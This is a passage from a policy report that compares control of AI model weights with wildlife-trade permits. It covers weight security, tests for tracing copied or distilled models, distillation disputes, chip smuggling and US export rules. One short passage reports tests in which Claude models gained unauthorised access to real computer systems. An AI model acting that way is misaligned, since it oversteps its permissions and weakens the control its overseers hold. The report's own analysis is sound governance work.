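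In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3, which she considered well below what they needed to defend against a state such as China.

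Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider could miss some defences, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story. But the company's own documents support the broad conclusion. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described its new measures as protecting weights against non-state threats. Its August 2026 risk report still leaves out sophisticated insiders and the most advanced attacks by states, according to ai.rud.is, and says that no leading developer meets that standard.

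Other observers agree on the level and differ mainly in how much it worries them. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai puts leading companies broadly at level 3 and mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises Anthropic for publishing so many of its own failures, but thinks that leaving state attackers out of scope is no longer good enough given what its newest models can do.

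Anthropic expects the theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security is uneven, so there are more places to protect. Attackers' skills may also improve faster than defences. And as companies get better at stopping people from misusing hosted models or training rivals on their output, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. In Indonesia, tighter rules on wild reptiles similarly made false captive-bred declarations more valuable.

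Holders may also have to guard against the models themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Few holders and short leads

The 50 holders in the example are probably too many for a closed frontier model, whose developer may share the weights with only a few cloud companies. At that scale, even a 2% leak rate per holder gives a total yearly risk of around 10%, and a regulator could inspect every holder closely, which no wildlife authority can do for every trapper, trader and farm. The holders also have strong reasons to prevent theft, because for many of them the model is most of what they have to sell, whereas a Jakarta reptile farm that launders snakes profits from breaking the rules.

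Counting organisations understates the problem, since each may keep copies at many sites. But a company can apply the same rules at all its sites, and a thief who gets past those rules still needs a large set of advanced chips to run a 2-terabyte model, which governments may find easier to track than copies of the weights.

A leak's effect on security also depends on what people can already download. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. A US government centre judged the model's hacking abilities to be about four months behind those of the leading American models. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit software flaws, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, the model the contractors had used without permission that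 spring.

On that evidence, good security around Mythos Preview kept its abilities out of general circulation for a few months. That may have been long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws it could find. The delay would help a welfare regulator much less. The release of GLM-5.3 does not help a stolen copy of another model, and if GLM-5.3 turns out to be sentient, nobody will be able to find everyone who has a copy.

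## Could a copied model be passed off as an independently trained one?

A holder would struggle to pass off copied weights as independently trained if an inspector could compare them with the original, because ordinary changes leave strong traces of the original. A model trained on another model's answers is much easier to pass off, because it need not contain any of that model's weights.

Someone who holds a restricted model without permission could falsely claim to have trained it, or to have adapted it from an open-weight model that needs no permit. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a commercial version of the first false claim. A start-up downloads another company's model, adjusts it slightly and claims to have trained its own from scratch, which lets it ignore the original licence.

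The second lie works only if the rules exempt published weights, as China's draft does and the abandoned American rule did. The exemption is reasonable, since a permit cannot recall a file that anyone can already download. But like the captive-bred exemption, it depends on a claim about origin, and the applicant knows much more about that origin than the official does. The exemption also becomes more valuable as the rules for closed models get stricter, because a company that expects to be refused a licence for a closed model has a reason to claim falsely that it was built from an open-weight one.

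Often no paperwork exists to contradict a claim that a copied model was trained independently. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models name no parent model, and nobody verifies the parents that the others name.

### What each change does to a model

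The simplest check is to compare the files' hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. This identifies an unaltered copy, but *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that it fails after any change to the weights. Even a harmless conversion to another file format can change the hash, so different hashes don't show that two models are unrelated.

| Change | What it does | What the new model inherits |
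|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on new examples, which adjusts the weights | The parent's weights, somewhat altered |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, often as a weighted average | A share of each parent's weights |
| Reducing numerical precision | Rounds the weights so that each takes up less space | Nearly the same weights |
| Pruning | Removes some weights or whole layers | The weights that remain |
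| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | Some of the teacher's abilities and habits, but none of its weights |

After any of these changes except distillation, an inspector with both files can usually connect the altered model to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a reduced-precision copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B with the original. The pair scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of weights, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. They could also identify the models that had been combined in a merge, and for one published merge they estimated the proportions to within 0.011.

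A distilled student learns from another model's outputs instead of copying its weights, so its own outputs may give away the teacher, but comparing the two models' weights won't. The developer may also have started from an open-weight model, and can then truthfully name that model as the parent without disclosing the teacher. Similarly, a farm that buys a pregnant wild snake can present genuine eggshells, which don't show where the parents mated.

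### Comparing two sets of weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models grew from separate random starting points. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of small processing units, and the random numbers influence which unit ends up doing which job. Later training changes the units but normally leaves them in the same positions. The test uses this as follows:

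1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with the unit it most resembles in the other.
3. Check how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Calculate how likely that much agreement would be if the order were random.
5. Combine the results for all the layers.

For unrelated models, the pairing should look like a shuffled pack of cards. Even with only ten units, the chance that every unit pairs with the one in the same position is

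1 ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) ≈ 1 in 3.6 million.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the same design, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test flagged all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent was originally trained on. They also confirmed that the model leaked by a Mistral customer's employee descended from Meta's Llama 2.

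The inspector can choose the false-positive rate. At one in a million per comparison, checking a suspect model against 1,000 restricted models would produce a false match in about one investigation in 1,000. This guarantee depends on how the developer trained the reference model, so it holds even if the inspector knows nothing about the suspect model's training.

A holder can defeat this test by deliberately rearranging a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that tolerates rearrangement and differences in design. The second test has no exact guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. They also trained two very similar models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. The second test's lowest result was 0.027, which would count as a match at the common 5% threshold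 but is far from the results for related models.

Newer tests do well even at a fixed false-positive rate. Zhang and Goldstein's *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) reports that their method found every related pair in a shared benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate, while four rival methods found between 37% and 99%. Their method also gave strong results for models that had been trained on trillions of further tokens.

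A 1% false-positive rate is still too high for mass screening, because it would flag 100 of every 10,000 innocent developers. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so they designed theirs to give no verdict when the evidence is unclear. It wrongly flagged none of 107 pairs of unrelated models, which is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

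Thakur and Khoury's test distinguished altered copies from distilled students and independently trained models, and it still worked after what they call "checkpoint laundering". But the language models in their main benchmark had only about 30 million parameters, while the largest open-weight models have trillions.

### Testing a model through its answers

An inspector may not have access to a suspect model's weights, especially if a company offers the model only over a network. Nikolić and colleagues' test requires only the ability to send the model prompts. The inspector gives the same few thousand random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated "control" models, then counts how often the suspect model's next token matches that of each other model.

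Suppose the suspect model's answers match those of one possible parent on 60% of 3,000 prompts, and those of the most similar control on 45%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still have an innocent cause, such as two medical models having been trained on the same textbooks.

On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, the test was correct in 90% to 95% of the cases where it flagged a model as a descendant, and it found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. Asking more questions found more descendants but also produced more false positives. The choice of controls mattered more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of flags were correct on the more varied benchmark. The researchers expect the test to work less well after heavy retraining, and they did not design it to catch deliberate evasion.

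Later methods change what the inspector needs. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model, but it requires more detailed access to the original and also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact probabilities using only the suspect's outputs, but the tester must have the original model's training data and may need a great deal of text from the suspect. A developer could run that test on a suspected copy of its own model, but a regulator would need the developer's data.

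### Identifying a distilled model's teacher

Tests of weights don't help detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student model as independent by definition if its training started from its own random weights. An inspector has to look instead for patterns in the student's behaviour that match the teacher's.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that examining the student model alone was unreliable, so their method compares it with an earlier version of itself. Several candidate teacher models answer the same questions, and the inspector measures the probability that each version of the student assigns to each answer. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers gained the most probability between the earlier version and the later one.

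The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, tried this on 19 students they had distilled themselves and identified the right teacher almost every time. Without the earlier version, the same measure was always wrong for two of the teachers, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. When they applied the method to QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the best match was DeepSeek-R1.

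These tests covered students that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training. A developer may use several teachers at different stages, and testing for that remains an open problem. The inspector also needs an earlier or related version of the student that learned less from the teacher, and a new developer may not have published one.

Other research suggests the traces can be durable. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) examined two students of OpenAI's GPT models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and attributed both to GPT. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looks for the teacher's signature in models that others have since retrained. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) sets the false-positive rate in advance by training practice students, some distilled from the suspected teacher and some not. Its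 experiments separated the two groups completely.

However, resemblance alone should not be taken as proof that one model was copied from another. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

| Test | What the inspector needs | False positives | After heavy retraining | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
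| Hash | Both files | Almost none | Fails after any change | Cannot detect them |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights, with the same design | The inspector sets the rate | Worked after 750 billion more tokens | Counts them as independent |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Both sets of weights | 1% in the benchmark comparison | Worked after trillions more tokens | Outside its scope |
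| Nikolić and colleagues | Replies from the suspect, possible parents and controls | 5% to 10% of accusations were wrong | Weakens | Not designed for them |
| Rawat and colleagues | The student's probabilities, an earlier version and possible teachers | Uses a 5% significance threshold | Not the main setting tested | Nearly always finds a single teacher |

### How model tests compare with animal parentage tests

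A descent test on model weights can use much more data than an animal parentage test. A laboratory might compare a parrot with its supposed parents at 20 genetic markers, whereas Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples about half a million numbers from each type of component in a model. The tool takes about two minutes to read a medium-sized model, while a live animal needs care until its test is finished.

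Both kinds of test need reference samples, but developers of closed models will be reluctant to give a permit office their weights, partly because the weights could leak from there too. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are only about 1.5 megabytes, so a developer could perhaps deposit a fingerprint instead. Someone independent would need to check that it came from the right model, just as someone other than the farmer should collect the DNA.

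Descent tests are worse at showing who copied whom. A chick is always younger than its mother, so age shows which is the parent, but Thakur and Khoury's test gives the same score whichever model came first. Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. If a restricted model and a suspect model were both fine-tuned from Llama, they will look related even if neither developer copied the other. A dated fingerprint would help establish which model came first. To tell siblings from a parent and child, an inspector could subtract the shared ancestor's weights from both models and compare only what each developer changed. Bin Adil and Aamir use a similar subtraction to analyse merges, and note that changes from separate training runs usually have little in common.

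### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In 2024, investigators showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM. According to Zhang and Goldstein, part of the evidence was that both models could read rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE has not been settled as clearly.

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025), measures how widely the weights vary in part of each layer, then compares how that spread changes from layer to layer in different models. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. In the paper, the group alleges "upcycling", which means using a smaller model's weights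 to start a larger one, and accuses Huawei of making false claims about its investment in training.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it had followed the licences for any open-source code it used, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Huawei also said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

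The accusations also covered Pangu's code. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports claims that the model repackaged code and architecture from Qwen2.5. Shared code would not show where the weights came from, since Huawei could have lawfully reused open-source code and still trained its own model. *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* (DIGITIMES) mentions anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, alleging continued training on competitors' models. Outsiders have no obvious way to check the posts' claims.

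The correlation is good enough evidence to justify an investigation, but it isn't proof. The same method found 99.2% of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate. But HonestAGI's main comparison covered only 12 models, or 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. HonestAGI also deleted its analysis from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. A test with exact probabilities would be more persuasive, and Huawei's training records might settle the question.

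### Accusations of distillation

The larger dispute in 2026 has been about collecting models' outputs. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical records. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

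In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of what it called the largest such campaign against it so far. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), the Chinese AI expert Tian Feng accuses American companies of trying to "kick away the ladder". In July, Beijing in turn accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing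 Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

The two sides agree more than they appear to, since Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Most of the evidence for that is in the American companies' own records, so outsiders have to trust the accuser, much as importing countries have to trust an exporter's permit office.

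Account records can show that someone collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers improved another model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Researchers could look for more direct evidence in the accused companies' open-weight models, with methods like those of Rawat and colleagues.

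Even if every accusation is true, no weights were transferred, so a transfer permit would not have covered the alleged distillation. A company that declared its distilled model to be its own work might not have been lying. A welfare regulator would have to assess the distilled model separately from the original, since nobody knows whether training a model to imitate a sentient model's answers would make it sentient too.

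### Could the developer have trained it?

An inspector who can't establish a model's descent can still ask whether its developer had the means to train it. This is the counterpart of the breeding-capacity test. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both the American rule and China's draft. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would take

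10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 290 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |

A developer that had only 1,000 such chips for a year could have performed about an eighth of the necessary operations, so it would have to explain how it trained the model. It might have used undeclared chips, found a way to train with less computation, or started from someone else's weights. A developer with 100,000 chips would pass the test easily, but it could still have copied the model. Indonesia's Burmese python farms passed the breeding test, but that result was inconclusive for the same reason.

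The test needs a reliable count of the chips and a good estimate of the operations. The inspector has to base that estimate on the developer's records or on experience with similar models, and that experience goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods each year halved the number of operations needed, then after three years 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about a year, and an inspector using the old figure would accuse an honest developer.

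This uncertainty already affects the dispute over distillation. DeepSeek's R1 model shocked Silicon Valley with its low cost in January 2025. Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, while Tian and others defend it as innovation. R1's low training cost fits either explanation.

Distillation also needs much less computing power than training from scratch. Suppose the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in all. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a student that uses 100 billion parameters at a time on all of that text would take

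6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations.

The 10,000 chips could do that in about 80 minutes. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, and some of the methods it describes, such as training the student model on tens of thousands of generated tasks, would take much more computing than this. But a developer that starts from an open-weight model avoids most of the computing needed for the original training. The capacity test is therefore most useful against a false claim to have trained a large model from scratch. It does little to expose a false claim to have adapted an open-weight model, so an inspector would have to compare the weights.

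## Which parts of an AI transfer regime could be enforced?

A government probably could not track every copy of a model, but it could watch the companies that train and run the largest models. There are few such companies, they need expensive chips, and most want to stay on good terms with the authorities. But the chips are hard to control too. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of them to China, using some of the same tricks as wildlife traders.

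### A few companies hold most of the hardware

Only a dozen or so companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train models near the frontier. Hardware is concentrated too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself.

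Companies of this size have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 even though that meant switching off two models for every customer. Michael Aaron Cody writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Cody thinks the reversal shows that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get similar abilities elsewhere. That is a good argument against the policy, but the company still complied.

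However, one American company obeying its own government is limited evidence. The US government could not have switched off a Chinese developer's model in the same way. A company may also obey the law while its employees or customers break it, as has happened with chips.

### Chokepoints for open-weight models

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many transfers or uses must pass through and that few parties control. The table assesses four possible chokepoints for a model whose weights anyone can download. The judgements are inferences from evidence elsewhere in this report.

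| Possible chokepoint | Who controls it | Does it work for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to publish | The developer and its government | Yes, but only once |
| Download sites | A few companies | Barely, because anyone with a copy can post it again |
| Large hosting services | Cloud companies | Yes, for people who use the model through them |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and a few other makers | It limits how many copies someone can run, if the model is large |

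*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people who download a model can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, so those safeguards are not a chokepoint.

Chips look more promising. An H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so simply holding a 2-terabyte model takes

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips.

In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each, so 25 would cost about $625,000. Someone who downloads such a model for free must still buy or rent that hardware, or run the model very slowly. Khawam's argument therefore holds for the largest open-weight models, as long as governments can control the chips, but not for a model that fits on one chip.

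History gives some support for concentrating on hardware. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. But wildlife is also physical, and traders still smuggle it.

### How many chips get past the controls?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100 equivalents measure computing speed, so one newer chip can count as several H100s.

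The researchers made the estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had gone missing or to China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and many other shipments presumably went unnoticed, so the researchers adjusted for both:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

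Suppose, for illustration, that half of the alleged chips arrived.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 176,000 |
| 25% | About 564,000 |
| 10% | About 1.4 million |

These figures are close to the median of 530,000 that Epoch AI's fuller simulation gave by this method. As with wildlife seizures, most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a rate of about 25%, partly because catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments.

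The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, and gives a median of about 700,000. Sellers are fairly easy to find because Chinese law does not forbid them to sell the chips. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The two methods use some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

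Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says only that this gap is consistent with smuggling, since the two customs services may classify the same goods differently. Researchers found the same kind of gap in Thailand's reptile imports from Kazakhstan.

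Whether 660,000 is a lot depends on the purpose of the control. It is about a third of China's computing power, a serious failure if the aim is to hold back Chinese AI, but only about 3% of the world's total. A regulator who wanted to know who was running most of the world's AI models could still find most of the hardware at known companies.

How widely the chips are scattered also matters. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 660,000 H100s in one place could reach the American and Chinese thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. A Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* about an order for 2,000 chips, which would need about four years to do the same.

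### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with sending billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant.

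Prosecutors describe a route with several stops:

1. At the defendants' direction, a company in Southeast Asia ordered far more servers than it could store or use.
2. The conspirators shipped servers from the United States to Taiwan, and from there to Southeast Asia.
3. They repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
4. For inspections, they set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were replicas that didn't work.

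The account of the route and the dummies comes from a Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the official announcement, adds that the scheme used false documents. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer so they could move them between real boxes and dummies.

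Prosecutors say servers worth $2.5 billion went to the Southeast Asian company, but they specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges.

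The stickers worked like the used neck tags that a dealer could put on a wild monkey. The dummies went further than anything the Indonesian reptile farms tried in 2006, when inspectors could see that the cages were empty. Even so, servers should be easier to check than animals. No quick test can show that a python hatched in Jakarta, but an inspector could have exposed a dummy server at once by trying to switch it on. An inspector could also identify a real server by a secret key stored inside its chip, which can't be peeled off like a sticker.

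Prosecutors have charged three other people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

#### Unopened boxes at Megaspeed

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about smuggling before the US Senate's banking committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said that Nvidia had followed export law and had not knowingly diverted anything. He attributed the smuggling to someone further down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer".

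Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. News reports cited by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in its equipment. Huang offered a partly innocent explanation: data centres often leave computers in their boxes for weeks or months. But he said Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia from checking some shipments. "At some point, we got the impression they didn't want us to look," he said, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

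Nvidia knew how many chips it had sold and could refuse to sell more, which gave it two advantages over most wildlife inspectors. But it also stood to lose billions of dollars in sales if it investigated too closely, so a regulator should not leave the counting to the seller.

### The November 2026 chip rule

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand when he opened the hearing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap.

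Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

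12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the same useful speed as before, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low enough to obstruct frontier training. The rule also counts linked data centres as one. But 760 H100s could hold 30 copies of a 2-terabyte model, and the copies can run in unlinked data centres. A limit that works well against training may therefore do little to control how many copies of a finished model someone runs.

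The rule has three other features that bear on permits for models:

- **Later changes of use.** A data centre that starts serving such customers after it receives its chips also needs a licence. CITES mostly loses interest in an animal once the importing country has cancelled its permit.
- **Risky transit countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
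- **An exemption by purpose.** The remote-access licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

Customers could misstate the purpose of a training run, much as wildlife traders misuse code C, the CITES permit code for captive-bred animals, to launder wild-caught ones. A customer who wanted to train a restricted model could claim to be improving a shopping site, and the data centre might not be able to tell that the claim was false.

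Nobody can yet say how well the rule works. Data centres that already serve covered customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the government is taking comments until January 2027. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with ending licences for some legal chip sales, would double America's 2027 lead over China in computing power from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make, and the hardware chokepoint may not last if China can make enough of them.

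### A permit to run a model

CITES checks animals when they cross a border, but an animal can suffer wherever it is. A model stored on a drive, by contrast, performs no computation. If experience requires a running program, as seems likely on Bostrom and Shulman's account, stored weights have no experiences, and copying them does the model no harm until someone runs the copy. A welfare regulator might then do better to license the people who run models than to regulate the files.

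*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, an essay on a blog about digital minds, comes close to proposing this. Before deploying a model, the developer would submit it for tests of "moral patiency markers", features that might indicate that its interests matter morally. The essay's examples include continual learning and certain kinds of recurrent processing. A model with few markers could be deployed, one with more would face further tests, and above a certain threshold the developer would need a licence.

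To get the licence, the developer might have to show that it would preserve the model's weights, interview the model about its welfare and give it some way to leave an interaction. It would also have to log and report how it treated the model in use. The essay's proposal is meant to encourage many developers to avoid these requirements by building systems with fewer markers. Some might hide the markers instead, so the essay also proposes measures against gaming. The wildlife trade suggests that this risk is serious, since reptile farms that could not meet the captive-bred conditions cheaply often falsely claimed that they had.

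The essay's licence applies to the developer. To cover open-weight models, a regulator would have to extend it to anyone who runs a qualifying model above some scale, including cloud companies. Inspectors could then use a version of the breeding-capacity test. If a licence allowed 100 copies of a 2-terabyte model at once, the operator would need about 2,500 H100s to hold them. An inspector who found 10,000 could ask the operator to explain the other 7,500.

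The number of copies may be the wrong thing to count. One loaded copy can answer many users at once, and nobody knows whether that would amount to one experience or hundreds. A regulator would have to choose a unit before setting a limit, and logs of the work done might be more useful than a count of chips.

#### Small operators and shrinking models

Operator permits would miss people who run models privately, and this may matter more than one would expect from their share of the hardware. If the smuggled chips were 660,000 actual H100s, they could hold about 26,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model, although they make up only 3% of the world's computing power. Some of the worst treatment of models might also happen on private machines, where there is no company to inspect and no customer to complain.

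Models can also shrink until the hardware no longer gives them away.

| Model size | Bytes per parameter | File size | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters | 1 | 2 terabytes | 25 |
| 2 trillion parameters | 0.5 | 1 terabyte | 13 |
| 65 billion parameters | 2 | 130 gigabytes | 2 |
| 65 billion parameters | 0.5 | 33 gigabytes | 1 |

The smallest of these would also run on a well-equipped home computer, and a developer can distil some of a large model's abilities into one that size. To enforce permits on such models, a regulator would have to monitor private computers. Most people would reasonably resent that, and the scheme would probably lose its public support.

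These objections are strong against a scheme presented as protecting every copy, but weaker against one that covers large operators and is explicit about what it leaves out. Governments regulate commercial animal breeders more closely than pet owners for similar reasons, although neighbours may hear when a dog is mistreated, which is not true of a model.

### Who checks the permit office?

Failures under CITES suggest several questions that the designers of an AI permit should settle in advance. The table gives possible answers, none of which is existing policy.

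| What went wrong under CITES | Design question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea's permit office vouched for its own false ape permits | Who issues the permit? | Regulators on both sides of a transfer, each after its own checks |
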